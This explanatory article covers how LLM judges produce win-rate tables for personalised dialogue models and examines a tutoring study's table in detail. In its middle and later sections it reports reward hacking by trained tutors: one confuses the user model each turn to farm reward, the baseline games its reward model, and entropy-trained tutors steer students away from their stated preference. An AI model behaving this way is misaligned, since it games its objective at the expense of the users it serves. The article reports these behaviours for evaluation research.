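# Win-rate tables for personalised dialogue models: how automated judges produce them and how far they can be trusted

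## How an automated judge produces a win-rate table

A personalised dialogue model is a language model that adapts a conversation to the person it is talking to, either because of a prompt or through additional training. For example, a tutoring model might teach the same lesson through a story to one student and through a practical exercise to another. To test a new personalisation method, researchers compare a model that has it with a baseline, which is a model without the method that is otherwise as similar as they can make it. Both models hold conversations, and another language model, the judge, reads one conversation from each and picks the one that better meets a stated criterion. A model's win rate over another is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picks its conversation. Studies with more than two models often print the win rates as a table with one row and one column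 per model, where each cell gives the win rate of the row model over the column model.

The user in these tests is often a language model too. Researchers prompt this simulated user with a preference or profile, called its user type, which they hide from the model under test. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used simulated students who preferred either storytelling or hands-on activities. The tutor's prompt named only the lesson topic, so the tutor had to work out the preference from what the student said. Their training method, CURIO, rewards the tutor for each turn that makes the student's type easier to infer. Their baseline was trained only on a reward for the quality of the whole conversation.

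Some personalisation tasks need no judge. In a second task from the same study, a model recommended exercise to simulated customers, and a fixed rule assigned each customer one correct strategy out of eight, so the researchers only had to count matches. Over 200 conversations, the baseline matched 68.5% of the time and the best CURIO model 87.5%. A lesson on the circulatory system has no such answer key, so somebody has to read the two lessons and decide which one suited the student, and hiring people to read thousands of them is expensive.

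### Why researchers compare pairs

A judge could also mark each conversation separately, say out of ten, but language models use few of the available marks. In an experiment from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scoring from 0 to 100 gave only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of response pairs received identical scores. When the same judge compared 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always named a winner and its choices improved substantially, so it had real preferences that the coarse marks didn't show.

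Comparisons also tend to match human opinion better than ratings do, as earlier work summarised in *Who can we trust?* (2026) found. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) chose comparisons for this reason when they built a training set for dialogue evaluation in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) found strong agreement between a Gemini judge and human evaluators with both methods, but the judge needed six worked examples in the prompt for ratings and none for comparisons.

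A comparison records which answer won but not by how much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes two small OpenAI models that each scored two sets of answers on a ten-point scale. The sets' average scores differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither gap was statistically significant. When asked to choose, both judges still named winners, and on many questions with almost no gap in score, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) even documents cases in which the answer with the lower score wins the direct comparison. A win rate also depends on the opponent, so a tutor that beats a poor baseline nine times in ten may still be a poor tutor. This is why grading and similar uses still require absolute scores, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out.

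### From simulated users to a filled cell

Researchers first draw simulated users and topics. They might pair a student who likes hands-on activities with a lesson on the circulatory system. Every model then converses with the same simulated users. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn dialogue, ran each of 17 models through 200 dialogues of up to ten turns.

"The same simulated user" means the same profile and topic, but not the same words. The simulated student responds to whatever the tutor has just said, so two conversations that start from one profile can be quite different by the third turn. Some of this variation is desirable, because a tutor who asks good questions deserves the informative answers, but some of it is due to chance. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this variation in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement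 Learning*, a study of voice models that listen and speak at once. They held the user's side of each dialogue fixed and compared only what the models did around it. This method suits questions of timing but would be useless for testing whether a tutor can draw out a preference.

Next, the researchers pair the conversations by user, comparing model A's lesson for a student with model B's lesson for the same student. Some students are easier to please than others, and pairing keeps either model from gaining an advantage by teaching more of those students.

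Each pair then goes to the judge with a criterion. Wan and colleagues used Google's Gemini as the judge. They labelled the two lessons Interaction 1 and Interaction 2, told the judge which learning style the student preferred, and asked which interaction adapted to it better. The tutor had not been told this preference and had to discover it. A different prompt, about the general quality of the teaching, produced a separate table. In *PRISM-X* (2026), the simulated user is also the judge and ranks its own conversations with four assistants from best to worst, which yields six pairwise verdicts.

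A judge may favour text from related models. *Enjoy Your Talk* requires the simulator, judge and tested model to come from different model families, but its main runs used one Gemini model as both simulator and primary judge. A separate check replaced the judge with a DeepSeek model.

A program has to turn the judge's reply into a count. Wan and colleagues asked for a single sentence of the form "Interaction (1 or 2) is better because...", so the program need only extract the digit. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes sample code for a slightly longer routine. The program randomly chooses which response the judge sees first, the judge gives a brief justification and then a verdict in a fixed format, and the program translates "first" or "second" back into the name of a model. Without this last step, the cell would record how often the judge chose the first position, regardless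 of which model's response was there. Replies that don't fit the format yield no usable verdict. Li and colleagues counted a result only if it matched their required format and contained no error.

The last step is to divide each model's wins by the number of usable comparisons. If the judge preferred A in 63 of 90 usable comparisons with B, the cell in row A and column B is 70%.

### The number of pairs and the mirror cell

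A set of m models forms m(m − 1)/2 pairs, because each model has m − 1 possible opponents and multiplying m by m − 1 counts every pair twice. Wan and colleagues compared seven models on tutoring, which makes 21 pairs. *Enjoy Your Talk* has 17 models, which would make 136. Each pair needs its own batch of judged conversations, and judging every batch in both orders doubles the number of judgments.

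A full table for seven models has 42 filled cells, two for each pair, plus a diagonal of dashes where a model would meet itself. The entry with row and column exchanged is the mirror cell. If the judge must always name a winner, every comparison that A doesn't win is a win for B, and therefore

win rate of A over B + win rate of B over A = 100%.

Half the table is then redundant. A reader can check the other half against it, though, and a sum that misses 100 by more than rounding means that something else went into the numbers. Ties or lost verdicts that stay in the denominator push the sum below 100, since they count as a win for neither model. If a researcher fills the two cells from separate runs of the judge, the sum can land on either side. (Some researchers go on to fit one strength score per model to all the cells, which replaces the table with a ranking.)

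### One hundred pairs and four win rates

Judges sometimes prefer a conversation because of its position in the prompt, which is called position bias. The usual precaution is an order swap, in which the judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researcher must then decide how to count the two verdicts.

A judge might compare 100 pairs of conversations from models A and B, seeing each pair in both orders. In this example, it picks A both times in 60 pairs and B both times in 20. In the remaining 20, it picks whichever conversation came first.

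| How the researcher counts | A's wins | Out of | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order only, A always first | 80 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| All verdicts from both orders | 140 | 200 | 70% | 30% |
| Flipped pairs dropped | 60 | 80 | 75% | 25% |
| Only consistent wins, over all pairs | 60 | 100 | 60% | 20% |

The models and the judge are the same in every row, yet A's lead over B is 60 points by one method of counting and 40 by two others. If A had always come second, the single-order figure would have been 60% to 40%. Tossing a coin to decide the order of each pair, as in the sample code above, gives A about 70% on average, with a standard deviation of roughly two points from the tosses alone.

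The last row also breaks the mirror-cell rule, because 60% and 20% add up to only 80%. The missing 20% are the flipped pairs. The sum can also exceed 100%. If the researcher fills each cell from the run in which the row model came first, A's cell is 80% and B's is 40%, for a total of 120%.

Not all published studies control for the order in which the judge sees the candidates. Li and colleagues randomised it in a small calibration test of their judge, but the baseline seems to have come first in the main comparison, since their appendix lists it as candidate A in all of those runs. *DIAL* (2026) presented every record to 22 judges in both orders.

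### How far chance can move a cell

A different draw of users would have given a somewhat different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random sample from a much larger population and sets out the standard formulas for how far a result may stray. For outcomes that are either a win or a loss, with observed win rate p (as a fraction) over n independent comparisons, the standard error is

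$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of p. At p = 0.5 and n = 100 the standard error is 5 points, so a printed 55% is entirely compatible with two equally good models. Four hundred comparisons halve the error to 2.5 points, and only then does 55% begin to stand clear of 50%.

Li and colleagues' results show how much the number of comparisons matters. Their judge preferred the new voice model in 20 of 26 conversations (76.9%) from one collection of recordings and in 264 of 381 decided comparisons (69.3%) from another. The formula gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points for the first win rate and 2.4 for the second, so the higher win rate is much less precise.

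The order swap produces 200 verdicts from 100 pairs, but using n = 200 in the formula would be a mistake because both verdicts on a pair concern the same two conversations. If A happened to meet a talkative student and taught an unusually good lesson, that luck affects both verdicts. The second reading checks the judge but adds no new student or lesson. In the example, the two verdicts name the same winner in 80 of the 100 pairs, far more often than they would if they were unrelated.

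A simple remedy is to give each pair a single score for A: 1 for two wins, 0 for two losses, and ½ for a split. The average is still 0.70. The variance of these scores is 0.60 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.25 − 0.70² = 0.16, so the standard error is √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points. Treating the 200 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 3.2 points and make the interval about a fifth too narrow. Miller's general formula for clustered data also gives 4.0 points. Under that formula, the standard error grows as the verdicts within a cluster agree more, and when they always agree, the whole cluster counts as one observation.

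The naive standard error understates the uncertainty more when clusters are larger. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Something similar can happen when a study builds hundreds of conversations from a handful of user profiles. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with several paraphrases of one question, and addresses it by resampling whole questions when estimating the error. The equivalent in a personalisation study would be to resample whole pairs, or whole profiles where several pairs share one.

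A large table also makes false positives more likely, because it contains many comparisons. Testing 21 pairs of equally good models at the 5% level will produce about one false positive on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which of two models ranks higher hold up only if the analysis both pairs the scores by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

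The formula fails for a cell of zero because it returns a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model can never win. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, instead gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n after no wins in n independent comparisons. If the true win rate is p, the probability of no wins is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The upper bound is therefore about 3% after no wins in 100 comparisons and 10% after none in 30. Medical researchers apply the rule to side effects that no patient in a trial has shown, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For a cell of 100%, the lower bound is 1 − 3/n. Here too, it's safer to use the number of pairs as n than the number of verdicts.

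### What studies do with ties

Wan and colleagues' prompt did not allow ties, but most of the other dialogue studies mentioned here do. Tang and colleagues had their judges answer "A", "B" or "Fair" on ten aspects of a dialogue, including personalisation. Li and colleagues told their judge to answer "tie" when two candidates were similar, and then calculated win rates without the ties. Excluding ties can change the win rate substantially. On the use of short listener signals such as "mm-hm", their judge recorded 261 wins for the new model, 54 losses and 68 ties. The reported win rate is 82.9%, which is 261 out of 315. It would be 68.1% over all 383 comparisons, or 77.0% if each tie counted as half a win.

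Leaving ties out has a long precedent. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), whose protocol many later studies follow, counts only non-tie votes when it relates agreement to the gap between two models. *DIAL* also excludes ties, then repeats the analysis with ties as half wins and reaches the same qualitative conclusions. This check takes little effort, and more studies could run it. *MindTailor* (2026), on personalised emotional support, reports agreement between judges with and without ties. Much of the disagreement between two of its judges was over whether there was a winner at all. They chose the same label for 66% of items when "tie" was one of the labels, and for 82% of the items on which neither called a tie.

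Researchers may also record a tie when the judge changes its verdict after the order of the two answers is swapped. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this rule raised one Gemini model's agreement with people by 4.7 points on an ordinary set of questions. On a set of deliberately misleading questions with clear right answers, it lowered agreement for every judge, by 3 to 13 points, because recording a tie there discards a correct verdict.

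An automated judge may seldom call a tie even when it is allowed to. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, and gives this as the reason for many of the cases in which the judge and the human picked opposite winners. In *DIAL*, people marked about 30% of the Chatbot Arena records as a tie or as two bad answers, while the 21 judges that the study kept had tie rates between 0.2% and 17.5%.

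A few tables report ties, so the reader can recalculate the win rate with ties counted differently. In *Reward-Weighted Sampling*, a study of text generation rather than dialogue, Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2025) report 60.2% wins, 3.8% draws and 36.0% losses. With so few draws, the counting method hardly matters. It matters a great deal in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which compares models on programming tasks for different kinds of user. In one version of the analysis, the researchers counted every task that both models solved as a tie, and reported a win rate of 0.02 and a tie rate of 0.93. The two models were therefore level on nearly every task and the opponent's win rate was only about 0.05, though the 0.02 alone would suggest a heavy defeat.

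## A tutoring study's table, read cell by cell

The tutoring experiment that Wan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 is good practice for reading win rates. Two pairs of cells in its personalisation table don't add up to 100%, and one model never wins against one of its opponents. To interpret these cells, a reader needs to know how the seven tutors differ, because most of the odd results stem from the rewards each tutor received during training.

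### How the tutors learned

The experiment uses Education Dialogue, an existing collection of simulated lessons in which a teacher explains a topic, such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution, to a student with a preferred learning style. Wan and colleagues used two of the four styles, storytelling and hands-on activities.

Wan and colleagues explain on their project page that training involves four language models. The tutor is the only one that training changes. Another model plays the student, and a reward model scores the finished lesson. After each reply from the student, a user model estimates how likely each learning style is, based on the lesson so far. All four are small by current standards, with seven billion parameters in the user model and two billion in each of the others.

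The baseline is MTRLHF, short for multi-turn reinforcement learning from human feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, researchers train a reward model to predict those choices, and the model then practises giving answers that score well. The multi-turn version scores a whole conversation instead of a single answer. (Despite the name, language models stood in for the people here.)

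A single score at the end of a lesson gives the tutor little to learn from, because it doesn't show whether the useful step was a question in the second turn or an example in the eighth. Wan and colleagues also point to uneven data. If most students in the training data like the same thing, a tutor can get a decent average score by serving the majority without ever learning what the others prefer.

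CURIO keeps the score at the end and adds a smaller reward after every turn, calculated from the user model's estimate. If a student asks for something more practical and the estimate for "hands-on" rises from 50% to 80%, the tutor immediately earns a reward for having done something informative. The tutor is never given the student's true learning style, but the program that calculates the reward may use it.

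Wan and colleagues tried six versions of this added reward, so there are seven tutors including the baseline. In the formulas below, $b_t$ and $b_{t+1}$ are the user model's estimates before and after a turn, $u^*$ is the student's true style, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when both styles look equally likely. The formulas leave out constants and any discounting of later turns.

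| Tutor | Added reward for a turn | When the tutor earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Acc | $b_{t+1}(u^*)$ | The user model gives the true style a high probability |
| DiffAcc | $b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$ | That probability rises during the turn |
| DiffLogAcc | $\log b_{t+1}(u^*) - \log b_t(u^*)$ | The probability rises in proportion, so 5% to 10% earns as much as 50% to 100% |
| Ent | $-H(b_{t+1})$ | The user model is certain, whether or not it is right |
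| DiffEnt | $H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})$ | The user model becomes more certain, whether or not it is right |
| InfoGain | $D_{KL}(b_{t+1}\,\Vert\,b_t)$ | The estimate changes a lot, in any direction |

"Diff" in three of the names means that the reward is the change in the estimate at each turn rather than its level. Suppose a student likes stories, and the estimated probability of that style rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.8 and then 0.9 over three turns. DiffAcc adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.4, which is the final value minus the first. Further turns add nothing unless the estimate improves. Acc adds 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 2.3, and each further turn adds roughly 0.9. A tutor trained with Acc can therefore get a higher reward by prolonging the lesson.

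The Diff rewards are a form of potential-based reward shaping, which, under certain conditions, provably doesn't change which behaviour is best overall. Wan and colleagues hypothesise that these rewards make the best behaviour easier to learn. They have no such proof for Acc, Ent or InfoGain, but consider them reasonable to try.

The other important difference is whether the reward uses the true style. The three accuracy rewards (Acc, DiffAcc and DiffLogAcc) do. Ent and DiffEnt measure only certainty, and a user model that is 90% sure of the wrong style has the same entropy as one that is 90% sure of the right style. But a researcher could use the entropy rewards without knowing what each user really wants. In the exercise task, the success rate was about 84% with DiffEnt, compared with 87.5% with the best accuracy reward.

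Entropy training worked less well in tutoring. Wan and colleagues describe a tutor that insists on hands-on activities even after the student has asked for stories. They call this "controlling behavior" because the tutor steers the conversation to make the student look like a hands-on learner, which the user model then predicts with high confidence. The entropy-trained tutors did very well with one type of student and badly with the other, and an overall win rate averages the two results.

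The baseline, MTRLHF, also learned to game its reward. Its reward model scored lessons without knowing the student's preference, and the baseline settled on a blended style called "role-playing video", which earned spuriously high scores even though it isn't one of the real learning styles. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since the CURIO tutors also trained with an end-of-lesson reward. But the baseline's row and column describe one particular trained tutor, and a baseline with a better reward model might have been harder to beat.

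### What the judge had to decide

For the personalisation table, Wan and colleagues told Gemini each student's true preference and had it pick the better-adapted lesson. This is much easier than the tutor's task, because the tutor has to work out from a few replies that the student likes stories, while the judge only has to check whether the lesson contains storytelling. Telling the judge the preference is sensible, since its wrong guesses would otherwise add errors to the results. It also lets the judge penalise a tutor that confidently adapts to the wrong preference, which the entropy rewards can't do. However, the judge might accept fairly superficial signs of storytelling, so a tutor that announces "let me tell you a story" and then recites facts could look well adapted.

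Because the judge has to pick a winner, two tutors that both adapt very well to every student should split the verdicts about evenly, and so should two that both ignore the student. A cell near 50% could therefore mean either. Other cells help a little to tell these cases apart. If both tutors also beat a third one easily, they probably share something the third lacks.

### Reading along a row and down a column

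Most of the questions about the personalisation table in the paper's July 2025 version concern three pairs of tutors. Below are both mirror cells for each pair, with the number of verdicts used to calculate each cell.

| A and B | A over B | B over A | Sum | Implied wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTRLHF and Ent | 55.70% | 50.00% | 105.70% | 176 + 158 = 334 |
| Ent and DiffEnt | 43.35% | 55.06% | 98.41% | 137 + 174 = 311 |
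| InfoGain and Acc | 0.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0 + 316 = 316 |

In the original layout, Ent has a row and a column. Its row contains 50.00 under MTRLHF, the baseline, and 43.35 under DiffEnt. This means the judge preferred Ent's lesson to the baseline's in half of the comparisons, and to DiffEnt's in a little over two-fifths. Ent's column contains the other tutors' win rates over Ent, 55.70 for MTRLHF and 55.06 for DiffEnt, so a high number in the column is bad for Ent.

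The two cells are supposed to describe the same set of lessons, but their results differ. Ent and the baseline are exactly level in the row, while the baseline is ahead by more than eleven points in the column, since 55.70% for one side of a forced choice leaves 44.30% for the other.

### How many verdicts are in a cell

Wan and colleagues don't state how many comparisons each percentage comes from. Readers can work it out from the rounding, because a percentage printed to two decimal places matches only a few fractions.

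One entry in the table is 0.63%. That could be one win in 158 to 160 comparisons, since 1/158 is 0.633% and 1/160 is 0.625%, two wins in 315 to 320, or three in 473 to 480. Ent's 43.35% against DiffEnt rules out 158 comparisons, because 68 wins would print as 43.04% and 69 as 43.67%. The same check rules out all the other candidates except 316, where 137 wins give 43.354%. The next total that fits both entries is 632.

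All 42 entries are compatible with a whole number of wins out of 316, which would make the 0.63% entry 2 wins. If the true total were 632, every win count would have to be even, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The separate results for the two types of student fit 158 comparisons each. These totals are inferred from the printed percentages, and only the researchers could confirm them, but it's hard to see what other totals would produce this table.

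The rounding doesn't determine how many different lessons there were. Education Dialogue's list of topics has 79 entries if two names that run together are separated and the respiratory system, which appears twice, is counted twice. Two learning styles for each topic would make 158 combinations, and 316 is twice that. Each tutor may have taught every combination twice, or taught each one once and had the judge read each pair of lessons in both orders. The match may also be a coincidence.

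With 316 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 5.5 points. If the 316 verdicts came from 158 pairs of lessons, each judged twice, the standard error could be as high as 4.0 points. The calculations below assume 316 independent comparisons, which gives the smaller margin of error.

### Two pairs that don't add up

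In 19 of the 21 pairs, the two mirror cells add up to 100%, within rounding, so the researchers seem to have normally judged each pair once and derived both cells from the same verdicts. If they had run the judge separately for each cell, many sums would have missed 100% by at least a verdict or two, especially for closely matched tutors, where a judge's verdicts often change between runs. Whatever went wrong with the other two pairs probably affected only those pairs.

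The larger discrepancy is between MTRLHF and Ent. Their cells add up to 105.70%, or 334 wins in 316 comparisons. Lost replies can't explain the 18 extra wins, because they only lower the sum.

Wan and colleagues also print the win rates for each type of student separately, which shows where the extra wins are. The mirror cells add up correctly for one type, but for the other they are 0.11 and 1.00, and one tutor can't have won 11% of the comparisons if the other won all of them. With 158 comparisons, 0.11 is 18 wins, which is exactly the surplus in the main table.

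The main table therefore averages per-type results that were already wrong, which rules out the simplest explanation, a typo in that table. The paper doesn't explain the error. Perhaps someone repeated the comparison for that type of student and updated only one of the two cells, a script read the wrong file for one cell, or someone entered a wrong number before calculating the averages.

If MTRLHF's 55.70% is correct, Ent's figure should be 44.30%, and the baseline's lead is just statistically significant (its 95% interval runs from about 50.2% to 61.2%). If Ent's 50.00% is correct, the two tutors are tied. We therefore can't tell from this table whether adding the Ent reward made the tutor worse at personalisation overall. A larger sample of students wouldn't help, because the 5.70-point disagreement between the cells isn't due to sampling error.

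The Ent and DiffEnt cells have a smaller discrepancy in the opposite direction. They add up to 98.41%, which leaves 5 of the 316 verdicts unaccounted for. The whole discrepancy is again in one type of student, but this time it is the type for which the MTRLHF and Ent cells added up correctly. Among these students, Ent won 0.06 of the comparisons and DiffEnt won 0.91, for a total of 0.97.

Lost replies could well explain the missing verdicts here. Gemini may have answered that neither lesson suited the student, or written something else that the program couldn't interpret. The study's separate table on conversation quality also has two totals that fall short, one by a single verdict and the other by two, which makes an occasional unusable reply more plausible.

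But all five missing verdicts come from just one of the personalisation table's 42 batches, each of which covers one pair of tutors and one type of student. If unusable replies occurred at random, the chance of this would be about one in three million. Something about those particular lessons may have made the judge less likely to pick a winner, or part of the batch may have failed for a technical reason. The gap could also have appeared if the batch was rerun and only one cell was updated. Wan and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy either.

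The five missing verdicts are enough to change the result of a significance test. Ent's 43.35% has a 95% interval that ends at about 48.8%, which suggests that DiffEnt is significantly better, but DiffEnt's 55.06% has an interval that starts at about 49.6%, which suggests that the two might be equal. Leaving out the missing verdicts gives Ent 137 wins out of 311, or 44.1%, with an interval that ends just below 50%, so the difference is still significant. If all five had gone to Ent, it would have 44.9%, and the difference would no longer be significant. DiffEnt is ahead in every version, but readers shouldn't rely on whether its lead is classed as significant.

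### A tutor that never wins

InfoGain won none of its 316 comparisons with Acc. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its true win rate is 3/316, or about 1%. If the verdicts came from only 158 independent pairs of lessons, the bound would be about 2%.

The 0.63% entry elsewhere in the table represents two wins out of 316. The 95% upper bound on that win rate is about 6.3/316, or 2.0%, because a process that produces 6.3 wins on average has only a 5% chance of producing two or fewer. Both 0.00% and 0.63% are best read as "almost never", and the difference between them is too small to justify ranking the tutors.

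A result this extreme rules out some kinds of unreliable judge. A judge choosing at random would have had less than a one in 10⁹⁵ chance of never picking InfoGain. If Acc's lesson really was better adapted every time, a judge that made random mistakes in 5% of cases should have given InfoGain about 16 wins. Under the same assumption, Gemini's error rate on this pair was at most about 1%.

Position bias is also unlikely to explain this cell. If each tutor's lesson came first about half the time, a judge that always picked the first lesson would have given InfoGain about half of the wins. That judge would have produced exactly this cell if InfoGain's lesson always came second, but the rest of the table makes such a judge implausible. With a fixed order for every pair, it would have produced only win rates of 0 or 100, and the table contains many values in between. A weaker bias could still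 have affected the closer comparisons.

InfoGain's total of zero means that it lost all 158 comparisons for students who liked stories and all 158 for students who liked hands-on activities, so averaging the two types hides no difference between them. Ent's 50.00% against the baseline, by contrast, averages very different results for the two types.

The cell doesn't show whether the judge applied the right criterion. A judge that always preferred the longer lesson, or the one that mentioned the student's preference more often, would also produce a result of 316 to 0 if Acc's lessons always had more of that feature than InfoGain's. Consistency rules out random error, but a consistent judge may still be measuring something other than personalisation.

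Like any win rate, the percentage also doesn't measure the size of the gap in quality. There is reason to think the gap was large, based on what the researchers found out about InfoGain.

Wan and colleagues attribute InfoGain's poor results to reward hacking, which means that the tutor found a way to earn its reward without doing what the researchers wanted. The reward is easy to exploit because it measures how far the user model's estimate moves in a turn, whether towards the truth or away from it. If a good question raises the probability of the true style from 50% to 90%, the tutor earns about 0.53 bits, once. If the tutor then says something misleading and the probability falls from 90% to 10%, it earns about 2.5 bits, and the same again when the probability swings back. A tutor can therefore collect this reward on every turn by repeatedly confusing the user model, but it soon earns almost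 nothing if it identifies the student's style and sticks to it.

DiffEnt doesn't have this weakness. In the same example, the user model is equally certain at 90% and at 10%, so DiffEnt gives no reward for a swing between them. Acc and DiffAcc both penalise a swing towards the wrong style, Acc by giving a smaller reward for that turn and DiffAcc by subtracting what the tutor had gained. This is why InfoGain could produce a much worse tutor than the other rewards that ignore the true style.

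Acc's 100% win rate came against a model whose training had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence that Acc is a good tutor. The comparison with MTRLHF is more informative, despite that baseline's tendency towards role-playing videos. Wan and colleagues report that all three accuracy rewards significantly improved personalisation against it.

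## The same table split by type of student

Ent's overall win rate over the baseline was 50.00%, but the two tutors weren't close with either type of student. Wan and colleagues' appendix splits the results by type. Ent won none of its comparisons with the baseline for one type and, according to its cell in the table, all of them for the other. DiffEnt won 0% and 96%, which average to 48%. An earlier version of the paper shows the same pattern, with 0.5% and 96% averaging to 48.25%.

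The badly adapted lessons almost certainly went to the students who like stories, because the researchers describe entropy-trained tutors that insisted on hands-on activities after a student had asked for stories. The table below labels the two types on that basis and leaves out InfoGain, whose training had gone wrong.

| Tutor | Win rate over the baseline, story students | Win rate over the baseline, hands-on students | Average |
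|---|---|---|---|
| Acc | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| DiffLogAcc | 73% | 78% | 75.5% |
| DiffAcc | 63% | 51% | 57% |
| Ent | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| DiffEnt | 0% | 96% | 48% |

Ent's 100% is doubtful, since the faulty mirror cell implies 89%, but the split is extreme with either number. A student who likes stories would do at least as well with DiffAcc as with the baseline, and much worse with Ent or DiffEnt. The averages don't show how much the choice of reward matters to such a student, because DiffAcc, Ent and DiffEnt average within nine points of one another.

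The result for the two entropy tutors also reverses with the type of student. DiffEnt has a modest lead overall. With story students, it won 91% of the comparisons and Ent won 6%. With hands-on students, Ent won about 80%, calculated by subtracting the story-student wins from the totals. So DiffEnt's lessons suited story students much better than Ent's did, though neither tutor ever beat the baseline with them.

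### How a reward for certainty produces a one-style tutor

Ent and DiffEnt reward the tutor for the user model's certainty alone. Suppose the user model begins at 50% for each style and ends the lesson 95% sure of one of them. A tutor that listens can get there by asking what the student enjoys and following the answer. A tutor that pushes can get there by proposing an experiment to everybody, because a student who goes along with it soon sounds like someone who enjoys experiments. These are the total added rewards for such a lesson, with logarithms to base 2:

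| Reward | Listening, any student | Pushing, hands-on student | Pushing, story student | Pushing, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffEnt | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DiffAcc | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| DiffLogAcc | 0.93 | 0.93 | −3.32 | −1.20 |

Under DiffEnt, pushing gets exactly the same reward as listening, so a tutor that ignores what the student said loses no reward if the user model infers the wrong preference. Pushing is probably also easier to learn, because it needs only one kind of lesson, while a listening tutor has to discover the preference and be able to teach in both styles. The score at the end of the lesson couldn't correct this, because the reward model that produced it had no information about the student's preference.

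The accuracy rewards do not favour pushing. Under DiffAcc, the pushing tutor's losses with story students cancel its gains with the others. DiffLogAcc penalises pushing more heavily, because a fall from 50% to 5% lowers the reward more than three times as much as a rise from 50% to 95% raises it. Under Acc, once the estimates had settled, a listening tutor would receive about 0.95 per turn and a pushing tutor an average of 0.50.

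Acc's results fit this account. It beat the baseline in 92% of comparisons with both types of student, and a tutor that taught everyone in one style could hardly have done that. But Acc might have put a story and an activity into every lesson, which could satisfy a judge looking for either. The equal win rates show that Acc served both types well, but not that it gave them different lessons. A researcher could test this by telling the judge that a student likes stories and having it compare Acc's lesson for a story student with Acc's lesson on the same topic for a hands-on student. If Acc adapts, the first lesson should usually win.

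### What a win rate near 50% can mean

The overall win rates of Ent and DiffEnt are near 50% because two nearly certain results cancel out. A win rate near 50% can also mean that the two models are equally good, or that the judge can't tell which is better. Splitting the results by type of student shows when results cancel out, but it doesn't separate the other two explanations, since both would produce about 50% for each type.

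DiffAcc's 51% win rate with hands-on students could mean that the judge was guessing, that it always picked the first lesson, or that it was responding to differences between the lessons. To find out which, a researcher could give the judge the same pairs of lessons again in the opposite order. If the judge is guessing, its two verdicts on a pair will agree only about half the time, and if it always picks the first lesson, they will never agree. If it is responding to the lessons themselves, it will mostly repeat its verdicts, choosing DiffAcc's lesson for some students and the baseline's for others, so the two tutors can be level overall even though their individual lessons differ in quality.

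Inconsistent verdicts may still mean either that the judge is weak or that the two lessons are equally well adapted, in which case even a good judge may waver. To test the judge, the researcher needs pairs with a known answer. For example, the judge could compare a lesson built around a story with one built around an experiment, once for a student who prefers stories and once for a student who prefers experiments. A judge that fails on these pairs is too weak for the task, while one that passes can recognise a large difference but might still miss a subtle one. Gemini's 316 verdicts for Acc over InfoGain suggest that it would pass.

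### How the mix of students changes the score

An overall win rate is a weighted average of the win rates for each type,

$$p = \sum_g w_g\,p_g$$

where $w_g$ is the share of users who belong to type $g$ and $p_g$ is the win rate for that type. Wan and colleagues appear to have used equal numbers of the two types. If 80% of the students had preferred hands-on activities, DiffEnt would have scored 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 96, or about 77%, instead of 48%. With 20% hands-on students it would have scored 19%. The tutor and its lessons would be the same in all three tests.

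The mix can also change the ranking. With 80% hands-on students, DiffLogAcc would score 0.2 × 73 + 0.8 × 78, or 77%, the same as DiffEnt. The scores would be equal even though DiffLogAcc beats the baseline about three times in four with both types of student and DiffEnt never beats it with the other 20%. If the share of hands-on students were slightly higher, DiffEnt would rank above DiffLogAcc. Only Acc would score the same with any mix.

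A researcher might reasonably want the test to match the population that will use the tutor. If four in five real students prefer hands-on activities, 77% is the correct estimate of how often DiffEnt's lesson would suit the student better than the baseline's. But it's a poor measure of personalisation, because a tutor can reach it by teaching everyone in the majority's style. Training on uneven data rewards the same shortcut. Reporting the win rate for each type of student avoids the problem, since readers can then weight the rates by whatever mix they expect.

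### The sampling error for each type

Each type has about 158 comparisons, half of the inferred total of 316, so the per-type win rates are less precise. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for all 316. If the 158 verdicts came from only 79 pairs of lessons, each judged in both orders, the margin could be as large as 11 points.

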